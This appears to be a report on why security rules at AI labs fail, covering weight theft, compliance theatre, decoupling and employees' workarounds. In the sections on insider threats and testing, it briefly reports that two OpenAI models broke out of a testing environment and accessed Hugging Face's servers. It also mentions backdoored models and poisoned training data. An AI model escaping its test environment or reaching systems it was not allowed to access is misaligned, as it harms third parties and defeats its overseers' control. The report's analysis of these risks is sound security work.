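# Why Security Policies Fail on Machine Learning Teams: Workarounds, Paper Compliance and the Proposed Remedies

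## What AI security programmes protect, and what compliance theatre means

Companies that build the most advanced AI models (AI labs) each run a security programme, meaning the staff, policies, technical controls and checks that protect their systems. A policy is a written rule, and a control is a technical or procedural measure that puts it into practice. Critics argue that many of the rules fail because security staff write them without the engineers and researchers who train the models. The engineers and researchers then find ways around the rules, while the labs keep passing their audits. The critics call this compliance theatre. Labs publish little about how their staff treat internal rules, so most of the relevant research comes from ordinary companies, hospitals, schools and charities, and applying it to AI labs always requires inference.

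### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, get the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and engineering skill. RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the lab could no longer monitor or restrict its use.

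Weights are also easier to guard than much of what surrounds them. They run to terabytes, so a lab can watch for a transfer of that size, and most people who use a model never need to read the raw numbers. The architecture, the design that the weights fill in, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the lab may never have had sole control of it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists research ideas, or "algorithmic insights", alongside weights among the assets that need strict access controls. The assets also include the training code, the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that give access to everything else, and the computing clusters on which models train and run, where an intruder could steal, alter or sabotage a model.

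RAND ranks attackers by their resources, and its five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) describe the protection a system needs against each rank. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs. SL2 covers most opportunistic attacks by professionals, SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for that level, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI labs still falls short of it. Labs do not publish their levels, but Lisa Thiergart, the task force's senior director, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading labs were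 somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

Security rules for employees are partly meant to protect against insiders, a threat that RAND's experts generally agreed was serious, though they disagreed about many others. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported on an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI, which researchers took as a reason for tighter limits on employees' access. A lab's own models can now gain unauthorised access too. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

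### One rule, from policy to audit

Suppose a lab adopts the policy that only approved staff may copy model weights. The infrastructure team enforces it with a control, a single storage system that holds the weights, gives read permission to a named group, requires a hardware key at login and logs every access. Once a quarter, a manager confirms the list of group members. An auditor receives the list, the manager's signature and a sample of the log, and a dashboard then shows the policy as met. All of these documents can be accurate while the weights remain easy to steal.

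This probably happens most often through an extra copy. A researcher with permission copies the weights to a scratch server to run an experiment, and anyone with an account on that server can then take them. An auditor who examines only the main store will miss that copy. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the same requirements apply to every copy, including any that researchers make on a separate server, and the lab should either block copies that break the requirements or regularly search the network for such copies.

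The word "approved" is another weak spot, because if the manager approves everyone who asks, a list of several hundred names satisfies the policy. RAND's experts disagreed about how long the list should be. Some insisted that weights are not secure unless it is cut to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

Machine accounts make the list even less informative. Training jobs often run under a shared account that can read the weights, so a person who is not on the list but can submit a job may be able to copy the weights through it, and the log will show only the account's name. For this reason, RAND's SL2 benchmark treats code that can access the weights as sensitive too. SL2 requires only that records exist and that staff can review them, so a lab can have a complete log that no one has ever opened. Continuous monitoring, by people and by anomaly-detection software,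 is introduced at SL3.

Finally, a lab may lose a model even if everyone obeys the rule. An approved employee can steal it, a danger that SL2 does not account for. An outsider can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. This does not require copying the weights, so a perfect record on copying does not protect against it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this to leading American models on a large scale.

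RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It warned that a very prescriptive framework can shift an organisation's attention from its particular needs to the list of requirements, but also that a lab can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and still build something insecure.

### Compliance theatre and its neighbours

Compliance theatre is activity that produces evidence of following a rule without providing the protection the rule was meant to give. An engineer who keeps model weights on a laptop and tells the security team is breaking the rule, but this isn't theatre because it produces no evidence of compliance. The weights are still at risk, but the people who must decide how to handle that risk know about it and can forbid the practice or grant an exception, which is a recorded permission not to follow the rule.

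Weak security can also be sincere. Defences specific to AI are new, and RAND left some out of its benchmarks for lack of evidence that they work. A lab that tries one and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake about attackers or technology. Once somebody demonstrates the failure, a lab that wanted protection will repair the measure or drop it. If the lab keeps the measure because an auditor or a customer expects the paperwork, it has become compliance theatre. The distinction is blurred, because an honest mistake that nobody re-examines for years will also become theatre.

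The term "compliance theatre" echoes "security theater", the security writer Bruce Schneier's name for measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. One example in *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. Those troops were a show of security for a frightened public, whereas compliance theatre produces records for auditors, regulators, customers and executives, and doesn't need to make anyone feel safer. The engineers who produce the records may know exactly how little actual security work was done.

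Schneier's partial defence of security theatre does not transfer well to the theft of model weights. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) considered the electronic ankle bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, so the bracelets mainly calm parents, which brings their fear closer to the true risk. That works where people fear too much, but they probably fear weight theft too little. RAND gave several reasons to suspect that current assessments understate the threat, one being that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Reassuring a lab's board in that situation makes its judgement worse. Schneier also noted that the bracelets protect the hospital in court, and a security record that would stop no thief can similarly protect a company from blame.

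### Decoupling

Sociologists have a broader term, decoupling, for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the intended result. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and programmes because society regards them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps with the work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, so an organisation that enforced them strictly would disrupt its own work or make public what Meyer and Rowan called "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". It therefore keeps the formal structure and lets people do the job as circumstances demand.

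Such an arrangement cannot survive much serious inspection, so managers keep inspection light or ceremonial. Outside bodies such as accreditors and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials at face value. In Meyer and Rowan's account, the arrangement lasts because of a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly and overlooks signs to the contrary. They did not think this fraudulent. Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally behind the official structure, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether society is worse off for it.

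Their essay is theoretical, illustrated mainly by schools, hospitals and universities, and it offers propositions for others to test. The theory should hold best where outsiders have trouble measuring results. A lab's models are fairly easy to measure by benchmarks and sales, but its security is hard to measure because a theft that nobody notices looks the same as no theft. The theory therefore seems to fit a lab's security programme better than the lab as a whole.

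*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) divides decoupling into two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy requires, as with the researcher's stray copy on the scratch server. In means–ends decoupling, they comply, but what they do has little connection to the intended result. The complete log that nobody opens is an example, provided the policy required only a log.

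Bromley and Powell argued that the means–ends form had become more common and more consequential, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to actually carry out their policies. They expected it to make organisations increasingly complicated internally, keep them in permanent reform, and divert resources from their main goals. In security, stricter checking may bring practice into line with policy while adding to the work that protects nothing.

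Both forms appear in field research, though in charities rather than AI labs. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities adopted planning without putting it into meaningful practice. Others made it a routine that was only loosely tied to their main goals. A gap of either kind does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. Compliance theatre at an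 AI lab could likewise arise without anyone planning it.

### The critics' claim in four parts

The case against security policies at AI labs combines four claims. Each could be true or false without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Engineers circumvent rules that others impose on them.** They use workarounds, ways of getting work done that avoid a control, usually without harmful intent, or they develop unofficial practices of their own, which researchers call shadow security. Observation and candid interviews can establish that this happens. To pin it on imposition, a study would also have to find less of it where engineers helped to write the rules.
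2. **They do so because the rules' authors did not know the work.** There are plenty of rival explanations, such as a release date, or a security team with no power to insist. Some authors also know the cost of a rule perfectly well and think it worth paying. RAND says openly that SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below.
3. **Formal checks hide the circumvention.** Testing this means setting audit results against what people actually do on the same systems. An audit that turned up the scratch server would count against the claim.
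4. **Joint working between security staff and model developers reduces it.** The evidence here would be a comparison, between similar teams or of one team before and after, and it would have to measure workarounds or protection. Friendlier relations between the two groups would not be enough.

The claim that security staff don't understand model training matters most for the choice of remedy. If engineers evade rules mainly because of deadlines, teaching security staff how training works will change little, even if workarounds are common.

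## What a security rule costs the people who must follow it

Most research on why employees evade security rules starts with the burden the rules place on them. A rule takes time away from a task that has a deadline. The employee puts up with it for a while, then runs out of time or patience and finds a way around it. If the workaround succeeds, colleagues adopt it. Researchers have documented each of these steps in ordinary companies, mostly by interviewing staff.

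### How effort runs out

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) traced how a rule meant to protect passwords made them less secure. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. American government guidance favoured frequent password changes, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. Employees who had to change their passwords would often choose simpler ones or add a new number to the old word, which made the passwords easier to guess. They then mixed up the numbered versions and wrote them down, making them easier to find as well.

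Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so everyone who answered it admitted doing this. The true share could be anywhere from half to nearly all.

The technology company required individual passwords, partly so that it could tell from its logs who had done what, but its staff worked in groups and thought shared passwords made more sense. Adams and Sasse argued that people who find one security mechanism senseless can come to see all of them as pointless. The security department then concludes that users are careless and brings in stricter rules, which take more effort and provoke more evasion.

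In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) coined that term for the limited effort an employee will spend on security before starting to evade it. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the decision to comply depended on the burdens and benefits employees expected for themselves and for the organisation. They recommended that companies manage employees' security effort as they would manage money.

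A team can easily exceed such a budget without noticing, because the load adds up across tasks and one quick new check may use up what other teams' checks have left. Timing the checks won't show whether the budget has been exceeded, because the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden that can be measured, according to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the research.

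Time pressure shrinks the budget further. The doctoral thesis *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016) gives the example of an employee who urgently needs a blocked website and opens it on a personal machine. A race to release a model before a competitor would presumably have the same effect at a lab. The thesis also lists drawbacks of compliance from earlier work by Weirich, only some of which involve lost time. Following a rule can cut someone off from a useful service, such as access from home. Someone who refuses to share a password can lose a colleague's trust and look paranoid.

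### A twelve-minute approval

Small delays add up quickly. Suppose a lab requires a second person's approval whenever a researcher opens a restricted dataset, and each of its 40 researchers needs six approvals a day. If each approval takes 12 minutes, every researcher loses 72 minutes a day and the group loses 48 hours, equal to the working day of six full-time staff. If the lab gets the approval down to one minute, the group loses four hours, or half of one person's working day. A secure default, meaning a setting that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it, might take none of their time.

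Suppose each researcher will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a day (also an invented figure). Two 12-minute approvals fit within that limit, but the third brings the total to 36 minutes, which is over the limit. If each approval took one minute, all six would take six minutes and leave 24 for the lab's other rules.

These figures are too high if researchers can do other work while they wait, and too low if the interruption breaks their concentration or leaves expensive computers idle. A researcher who is tired of waiting is unlikely to refuse openly. It is easier to get one approval in the morning and leave the session open all day, or to copy the data somewhere that needs no approval. The lab would then see fewer requests and shorter queues, and might think the process had improved.

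### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about ordinary internet users. Advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following it < Δp × H,

where Δp is how much the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Everyone who follows the advice pays the cost, usually every day, while the benefit goes only to the few whom it saves from an attack. Take an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim 10 hours. Even advice that stopped it completely would have to take less than 0.98 seconds per user per day to save time overall.

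Much real security advice fails this test by a wide margin. Phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to collect passwords, caught an estimated 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had little to gain from checking. Herley was equally critical of browser warnings about faulty website certificates because he found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm.

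Herley thought the advice had some use, since strong passwords are better than weak ones. But each new demand uses up effort that people could have spent on something else. Old demands rarely go away, because whoever retires a piece of advice takes on a burden and gets no benefit. Herley also admitted that nobody knew how often a weak or reused password led to a break-in. So the argument shows that the benefit of password advice is unproven, but not that it is small.

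The calculation comes out differently for model weights because a lab cannot undo their theft, whereas a phishing victim loses some hours. Suppose the 12-minute approval in the invented example protected weights instead of a dataset, and the six full-time staff cost $500,000 each, so that the approval cost $3 million a year. If a theft cost the lab only $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4 that RAND cited, the rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of theft by about 3.8 percentage points. The one-minute version would need to cut it by only about 0.3 points. If the lab also counted harm to the public, even smaller reductions would justify either version.

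The calculation is different for the researcher, though, because the 72 minutes come out of their own day and nearly all the benefit goes to other people. A rule can therefore be well worthwhile for the lab and still leave everyone who has to follow it worse off. Herley's argument helps explain why people in a lab evade such rules, but it is weaker as a justification for doing so.

### Shadow security in a multinational

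*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), which shares its main title with the later thesis, gives the fullest account of what employees do instead of following a security rule. The paper draws on 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. The interviewees worked in departments such as customer service, finance, network maintenance and IT, and none ranked above middle management. The company invited volunteers through its email newsletter, and its head of information security encouraged people to take part and promised not to identify them. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of $40. The interviewers asked what people knew about a set of company policies and how they had found them in practice, but didn't ask them to confess to breaking any.

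Kirlappos and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the transcripts instead of fixing them beforehand. All three authors coded the first ten interviews and agreed on a codebook, which one of them then applied to the rest. An earlier analysis of the material had identified three kinds of reasons for breaking rules: people did not know about the rule or the risk, compliance was too burdensome, or compliance was impossible.

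The employees seem to have taken security seriously. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Fifteen were careful even where they knew of no policy that applied. When the official method didn't work for them, many made up their own, which Kirlappos and colleagues called shadow security. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards.

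| What got in the way | What staff did instead | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms that blocked the task | Used unapproved methods, such as having a sender disguise a file as another type | 43 |
| Slow IT support and access set-up | Devised their own solutions | 38 |
| Too many rarely used passwords | Wrote them down and tried to protect the note | 37 |
| No timely access to information they needed | Improvised, for example by letting a colleague into their email | 28 |
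| Long waits for an account | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
| A slow or unreliable remote connection | Kept working copies of files on their laptops | 12 |

The groups overlap, and the 13 who borrowed logins illustrate the problem with slow access. One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving. In the meantime this person used other people's logins and could not have done the job without breaking a rule against sharing them.

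Some of the measures employees devised themselves protected very little. Someone who finds a memory stick can often recover its deleted files, and Kirlappos and colleagues did not know whether the employee with the unencrypted stick realised this. They warned that such practices give people a false sense of security. But people complied when protection took almost no effort. Nineteen interviewees gave examples, including one whose office was moving to shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out because somebody else might be sitting there the next day.

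Senior managers and the security department mostly didn't see this, but line managers often did. They decided who got access to what, answered questions about sharing information, and told their teams how to behave. The three managers in the sample had received no security training, and one said he or she relied on personal judgement when telling staff how to behave. Line managers shared their staff's priorities because both were responsible for getting the work done. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that line managers were complicit in the workarounds. New staff could learn the workarounds as part of the job, and one interviewee said disguising the file type was the first trick he or she learned from others.

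Little of this reached management. Eight interviewees said the company had ignored security problems they reported, and another 13 saw no attempt to improve anything. The company also didn't check how new controls affected people's work after introducing them. A security department in that position hears few complaints and can easily conclude that its controls are working.

### The same pattern elsewhere

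The same research group at University College London produced much of the other evidence, so there are fewer independent findings than papers. *Comply or Die Is Dead* (2013), by Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, reports on 126 employees' reasons for breaking rules and points to a conflict between security and productive work. It seems to draw on largely the same interviews as the 2014 paper. The second organisation adds more evidence. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found further examples of shadow security there, reported in *"Shadow Security" as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (2015). The thesis covers both organisations, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in all.

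Another group of researchers, including Blythe, Koppel and Smith, collected many cases of people getting around security controls. Their paper *Mismorphism* (2015) traces these cases to mismorphisms, places where one picture of a situation fails to match the structure of another. For instance, an access list might show that an engineer has left a project when the engineer still fixes faults in it every week. The list correctly records job assignments but not who does the work. On this view, lost time is often a symptom of a mismorphism, because the engineer loses time only where the system's picture differs from the real job.

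In *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied shadow IT, meaning hardware, software or services that employees use for work without approval. Shadow IT overlaps with shadow security, but people who use unapproved tools may not be trying to protect anything. The study took place at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm with more than 5,000 employees, many of whom handled clients' confidential data. The firm's policy forbade outside tools for business tasks, but of 450 survey respondents, more than 60% used self-installed software for client projects and 46% used it for general work. About a quarter used private devices or personal email.

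Van Acken and colleagues then interviewed 32 employees about their reasons. Ten needed a function that the approved tools lacked, four were doing what a client required, and five described a workaround to finish a task. But eight mentioned habit, which has little to do with the burden of a rule. The firm had a procedure for approving tools, but employees rarely used it. One said they didn't know who the IT department was, and that asking meant risking a refusal for something the project needed.

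Remote workers have fewer colleagues nearby to ask. Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024), in *Beyond the Office Walls*, interviewed 20 people who worked from home at least part of the week. They found that people complied when the employer's rules and tools matched their own ideas of what was safe and practical. One worker, for example, had such a powerful company computer that there was no reason to use another. When the match was only partial, some people obeyed half-heartedly, while others added their own precautions or replaced the official ones. One participant admitted to trying workarounds alone at home that they would not have tried in the office. Another used WhatsApp for work documents, against the rules, because co-workers did.

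### How common workarounds are

None of the interview studies counted workarounds. If 37 of 118 volunteers write passwords down, that is 31% of the sample, but it doesn't show how many passwords they wrote down or whether anyone misused one. Volunteers may have been unusually annoyed with security, which would raise the percentage. They may also have hidden their worst habits from interviewers whom the head of security had recommended, which would lower it. Nobody can tell which bias was stronger. Alromaih and colleagues tried to reduce the second bias by asking some questions indirectly, as if about another person. They also noted that participants could be wrong about their employer's policy, in which case a "workaround" might not have broken any rule.

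The survey at the Dutch firm comes closer to measuring how often people evade rules, but it too relied on what people chose to report, and most of the roughly 2,000 employees invited did not complete it. None of these researchers compared rules that security staff imposed with rules that employees helped write. Their evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that people evade burdensome rules than to the claim that they do so because somebody else wrote them.

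Researchers at an AI lab also have deadlines, and they are far better at building workarounds than most office workers. Copying a file from one server to another may take them a single command. But they may also understand better why the weights matter, and a lab can watch a few critical systems more closely than a multinational can watch everyone's passwords. Labs very likely have some workarounds, but the office studies give no basis for guessing how many. To get a number, a lab could search its own network for copies of weights outside approved storage, as RAND already suggested for security reasons, and ask the people who made them why.

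### The case for enforcement

All of this testimony comes from people with a motive to blame the rule. Criminologists use the term neutralisation for the excuses that let people break a rule and still think well of themselves, and many complaints about unworkable security would fit it. Kirlappos and colleagues noticed that most of the employees in their examples seemed to know they were acting insecurely and gave reasons why it was acceptable. At the Dutch firm, 17 of the 32 interviewees did not know the relevant policy. One interviewee had a good idea of the proper behaviour but admitted to not always following it. A faster approval process would not obviously change what these people do.

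Deterrence research treats such behaviour as a matter of incentives. On this theory, people are more likely to obey if they expect to be caught and expect the penalty to hurt. The theory is closer to the compliance budget than supporters of either usually acknowledge. An employee who weighs the burdens and benefits of compliance will presumably weigh a penalty as well, so a company could make evasion riskier instead of making compliance easier. Kirlappos, a critic of sanctions, cites a 2009 study by Herath and Rao as evidence that compliance improves slightly when detection is likely. Van Acken and colleagues found that 17 of their 32 interviewees were wary of unapproved tools because of the possible consequences, though these included harm to the firm as well as trouble for themselves.

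Motivation can matter even without punishment. At the construction firm that Adams and Sasse visited, security was poor and employees could see the threats for themselves, and they took exemplary care of their passwords. Some of the companies in these studies may also never have properly tested enforcement. The Dutch firm emailed employees who installed banned software, but van Acken and colleagues could not establish what happened after that. If the firm took no further action, its experience is weak evidence about whether threats of punishment work in general.

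Kirlappos objects to stricter enforcement for several reasons. Where workarounds are widespread, a company would have to discipline an unmanageable number of people, and false alarms would make the real offences hard to find. Employees who feel distrusted become less willing to report problems, and some may leave. Those who obey only out of fear may not understand the risk well enough to respond when it changes. Monitoring can also lead employees to commit a different offence. One employee told Adams and Sasse that he used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that those people would be blamed if anything went wrong.

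An experiment could separate the two explanations. Faster approval with unchanged penalties should reduce workarounds if the burden of complying is the main cause, while better detection should reduce them even with slow approval if the main cause is weak enforcement. The interview studies varied neither approval speed nor detection, so they cannot rule out the deterrence view. Enforcement looks most promising where people have a workable way to comply and the breach is easy to detect, as when a researcher copies weights to an unapproved server although an approved one is available. It can do little to prevent workarounds by the new employee who waits four months for a login, because that person could obey the rule only by not doing the job.

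## What security staff and model developers do not know about each other's work

When a rule leaves people no way to do their job, its author may not have known what the job involved. Critics think this is common at AI labs, because most security staff learned their trade protecting ordinary software, and building a model is different work. Model developers often know little about attackers. Researchers have questioned far more developers than security staff, so the evidence about what developers don't know is much better.

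### Rules made for ordinary software

Many companies' rules for writing secure software derive from Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a series of checks that runs from design to release. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to January 2002. After a worm exploited a one-line error in one of its products, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known bugs. The lifecycle grew out of that collaboration. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though much else about Windows changed in those years. The standard rules therefore reflect close knowledge of how developers work, but those developers were writing conventional software.

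One common rule requires a second person to review every code change, and automated tools to scan it, before it goes live. In an ordinary company, code follows a fixed route from the developer to a shared repository, then to testing and finally to customers, with security checks along the way. Experimental code may never enter that route. A researcher might edit a training script a dozen times in a day, run each version once and delete most of them. Reviewing every version could take longer than writing them, but a team that reviewed only what ships to customers would miss nearly all of them. Even a throwaway script may have permission to read the model weights, and a reviewer looking for bugs won't necessarily check that.

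Many security scanners look for dangerous patterns in a program's structure without running it. They find nothing if an attacker has planted false examples in the training data, because the program itself is correct.

Logging rules are hard to apply on shared computing clusters. On an ordinary server, the operating system records each program that starts, and security staff search the records for unfamiliar programs. On a research cluster, dozens of people may be running newly written code, so unfamiliar programs are normal. Siva Kumar and colleagues called machine learning environments "illegible" to security analysts. They recommended that developers identify the activities in their systems that could do the most harm and log them in a format that security tools can read. An analyst could hardly do this alone, because telling a routine read of the model's weights from an unusual one requires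 knowledge of the project.

Security teams also commonly set an alarm for unusually large transfers of data, but training a model involves large transfers all the time. A lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights, so that it can resume training after a crash. Suppose it saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour. An alarm designed for an office and set at 100 gigabytes would go off at every save. Staff would soon exempt the cluster, and the alarm would then miss a thief's transfer too.

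The alarm would work better at the cluster's outer boundary, as part of an egress control (a limit on what data or traffic may leave a computing system). Fewer large transfers should cross that boundary, although a lab that trains one model across several sites would have more of them. Security staff need to know where the checkpoints go to put the limit in the right place.

Downloads are another source of conflict. Many companies let staff install only software from an approved list, but researchers want to try packages and models published last week, and a list that takes a month to update is little use to them. Models are also hard to screen because they consist mostly of numbers. Files in some model formats can run hidden code when someone opens them, and a scanner may catch that. But an attacker can also train a model to misbehave on a particular input. This is called a backdoor, and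 it involves no malicious code for a scanner to find.

A well-made toolkit from an approved publisher can still produce a model that attackers easily fool. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected the algorithms in toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to withstand attacks on models, perhaps because the analysts were used to trusting software from large companies.

Rules on testing usually require a company to keep test systems apart from live ones and to use dummy data in tests. This works for a payroll program, but less well for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) published, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said that even a restricted environment has to give an agent the software packages and access that its task requires. Without them, the lab would learn little about how the agent behaves in normal use.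 Tests of hacking ability need even more freedom. In the 2026 evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, the models ran "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A rule that all safeguards must stay on would have prevented full testing.

But realism may not require access to the live internet. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described building an "offline world" for training and evaluating models. So a lab can sometimes have both realism and isolation if it is willing to pay for a more elaborate environment.

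All five conflicts also occur, to some degree, outside machine learning. Physicists share clusters, film studios move enormous files, and almost every software company downloads packages written by strangers. Many of the attacks that worry model developers are ordinary too. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI before mentioning any specific attack on models. The answers included 35 mentions of ordinary security problems, such as access control, and 21 of attacks specific to machine learning. One respondent's organisation had been "hit by crypto-miners pretty hard", meaning that intruders had used its computers to generate cryptocurrency. A security engineer can know how to stop such intrusions without ever having trained a model, so developers who complain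 that security staff don't understand their work may sometimes be making an excuse.

### What model developers know about attacks

Most studies of developers' knowledge concern adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on the models themselves. An attacker may poison the training data, craft inputs that fool the finished model (evasion), copy the model by sending it many queries, or work out whose records were used to train it.

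In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% said they knew about security, 28.7% about attacks on machine learning, and 17.3% about all three. Practitioners in general may know even less, since nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or that the topic didn't apply to them. The survey also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it, so people can evidently worry about attacks without understanding them.

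A year earlier, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) found relatively low awareness of security and privacy among practitioners. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic education. Later papers differ on the number of participants, with Grosse and colleagues giving 83 and a 2026 paper giving 72.

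Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) and found that many blurred the line between attacks on models and ordinary security threats. But the practitioners also thought about security across a whole workflow, whereas academics tended to study one model at a time. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks covers evasion, although practitioners worry most about poisoning and theft. Some of the apparent gap in practitioners' knowledge may therefore arise because researchers ask about the attacks that interest them.

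*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why developers know so little about security. The researchers noted that people usually blamed the lack of defences on missing knowledge, and set out to see whether that was the real cause. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and paid $89 each for 90 minutes. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. The interviewers let participants describe their projects before raising security, to see whether anyone would bring it up unprompted.

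Nearly half of the developers did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Several thought security had nothing to do with their field. One knew that training data must not leak but did not think models themselves raised any security issue. That misconception would be serious at a lab whose most valuable secret is its model, though staff there have much more reason to know better.

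Mink and colleagues found that practitioners mostly learned what their projects, employers and degree courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Clients and managers set many of these requirements but probably didn't know about the attacks either. Company training covered passwords and phishing. One interviewee had taken security certifications "to convince the big clients", but they did not cover attacks on models. Few practitioners could learn about the attacks from colleagues, since only one of the 21 interviewees reported working with experts in machine learning security. That person did data science for an American defence intelligence agency and said the team saw such attacks "all the time".

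Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, used a ten-minute online survey of twelve professionals to examine which professional backgrounds were linked to concern about these attacks. The researchers recruited some of them through a 2023 conference, so the answers may be considerably older than the paper. People with security education or work experience were more likely to be concerned (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035). The p-value is the probability of finding at least as strong a link by chance if there were none, and researchers usually accept a link when it is below 0.05. The links for machine learning education and experience missed that threshold (p = 0.101 and p = 0.056).

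The experience figures are too close together to show that a security background matters and a machine learning background doesn't. Ten of the 12 respondents had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. Boenisch and colleagues had a much larger sample and found that awareness rose with experience in the field, but they didn't measure concern.

In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two hacking exercises, including one in which the students poisoned the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of the students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The session took an hour, so changing this belief may not take long. But most of the students specialised in information security, and the study had no comparison group. It also did not test whether the exercises changed how anyone builds or protects a model.

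### What security staff know about models

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none was a startup.

Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that had not answered satisfactorily. All 28 said the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

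These counts describe organisations, so they don't show whether security staff knew less than developers. The paper's evidence about security staff is mostly qualitative, such as analysts' misplaced trust in the toolkits. Most analysts also had no means of detecting or responding to an attack on a model. Even an analyst with the right knowledge could not have done either without suitable tools.

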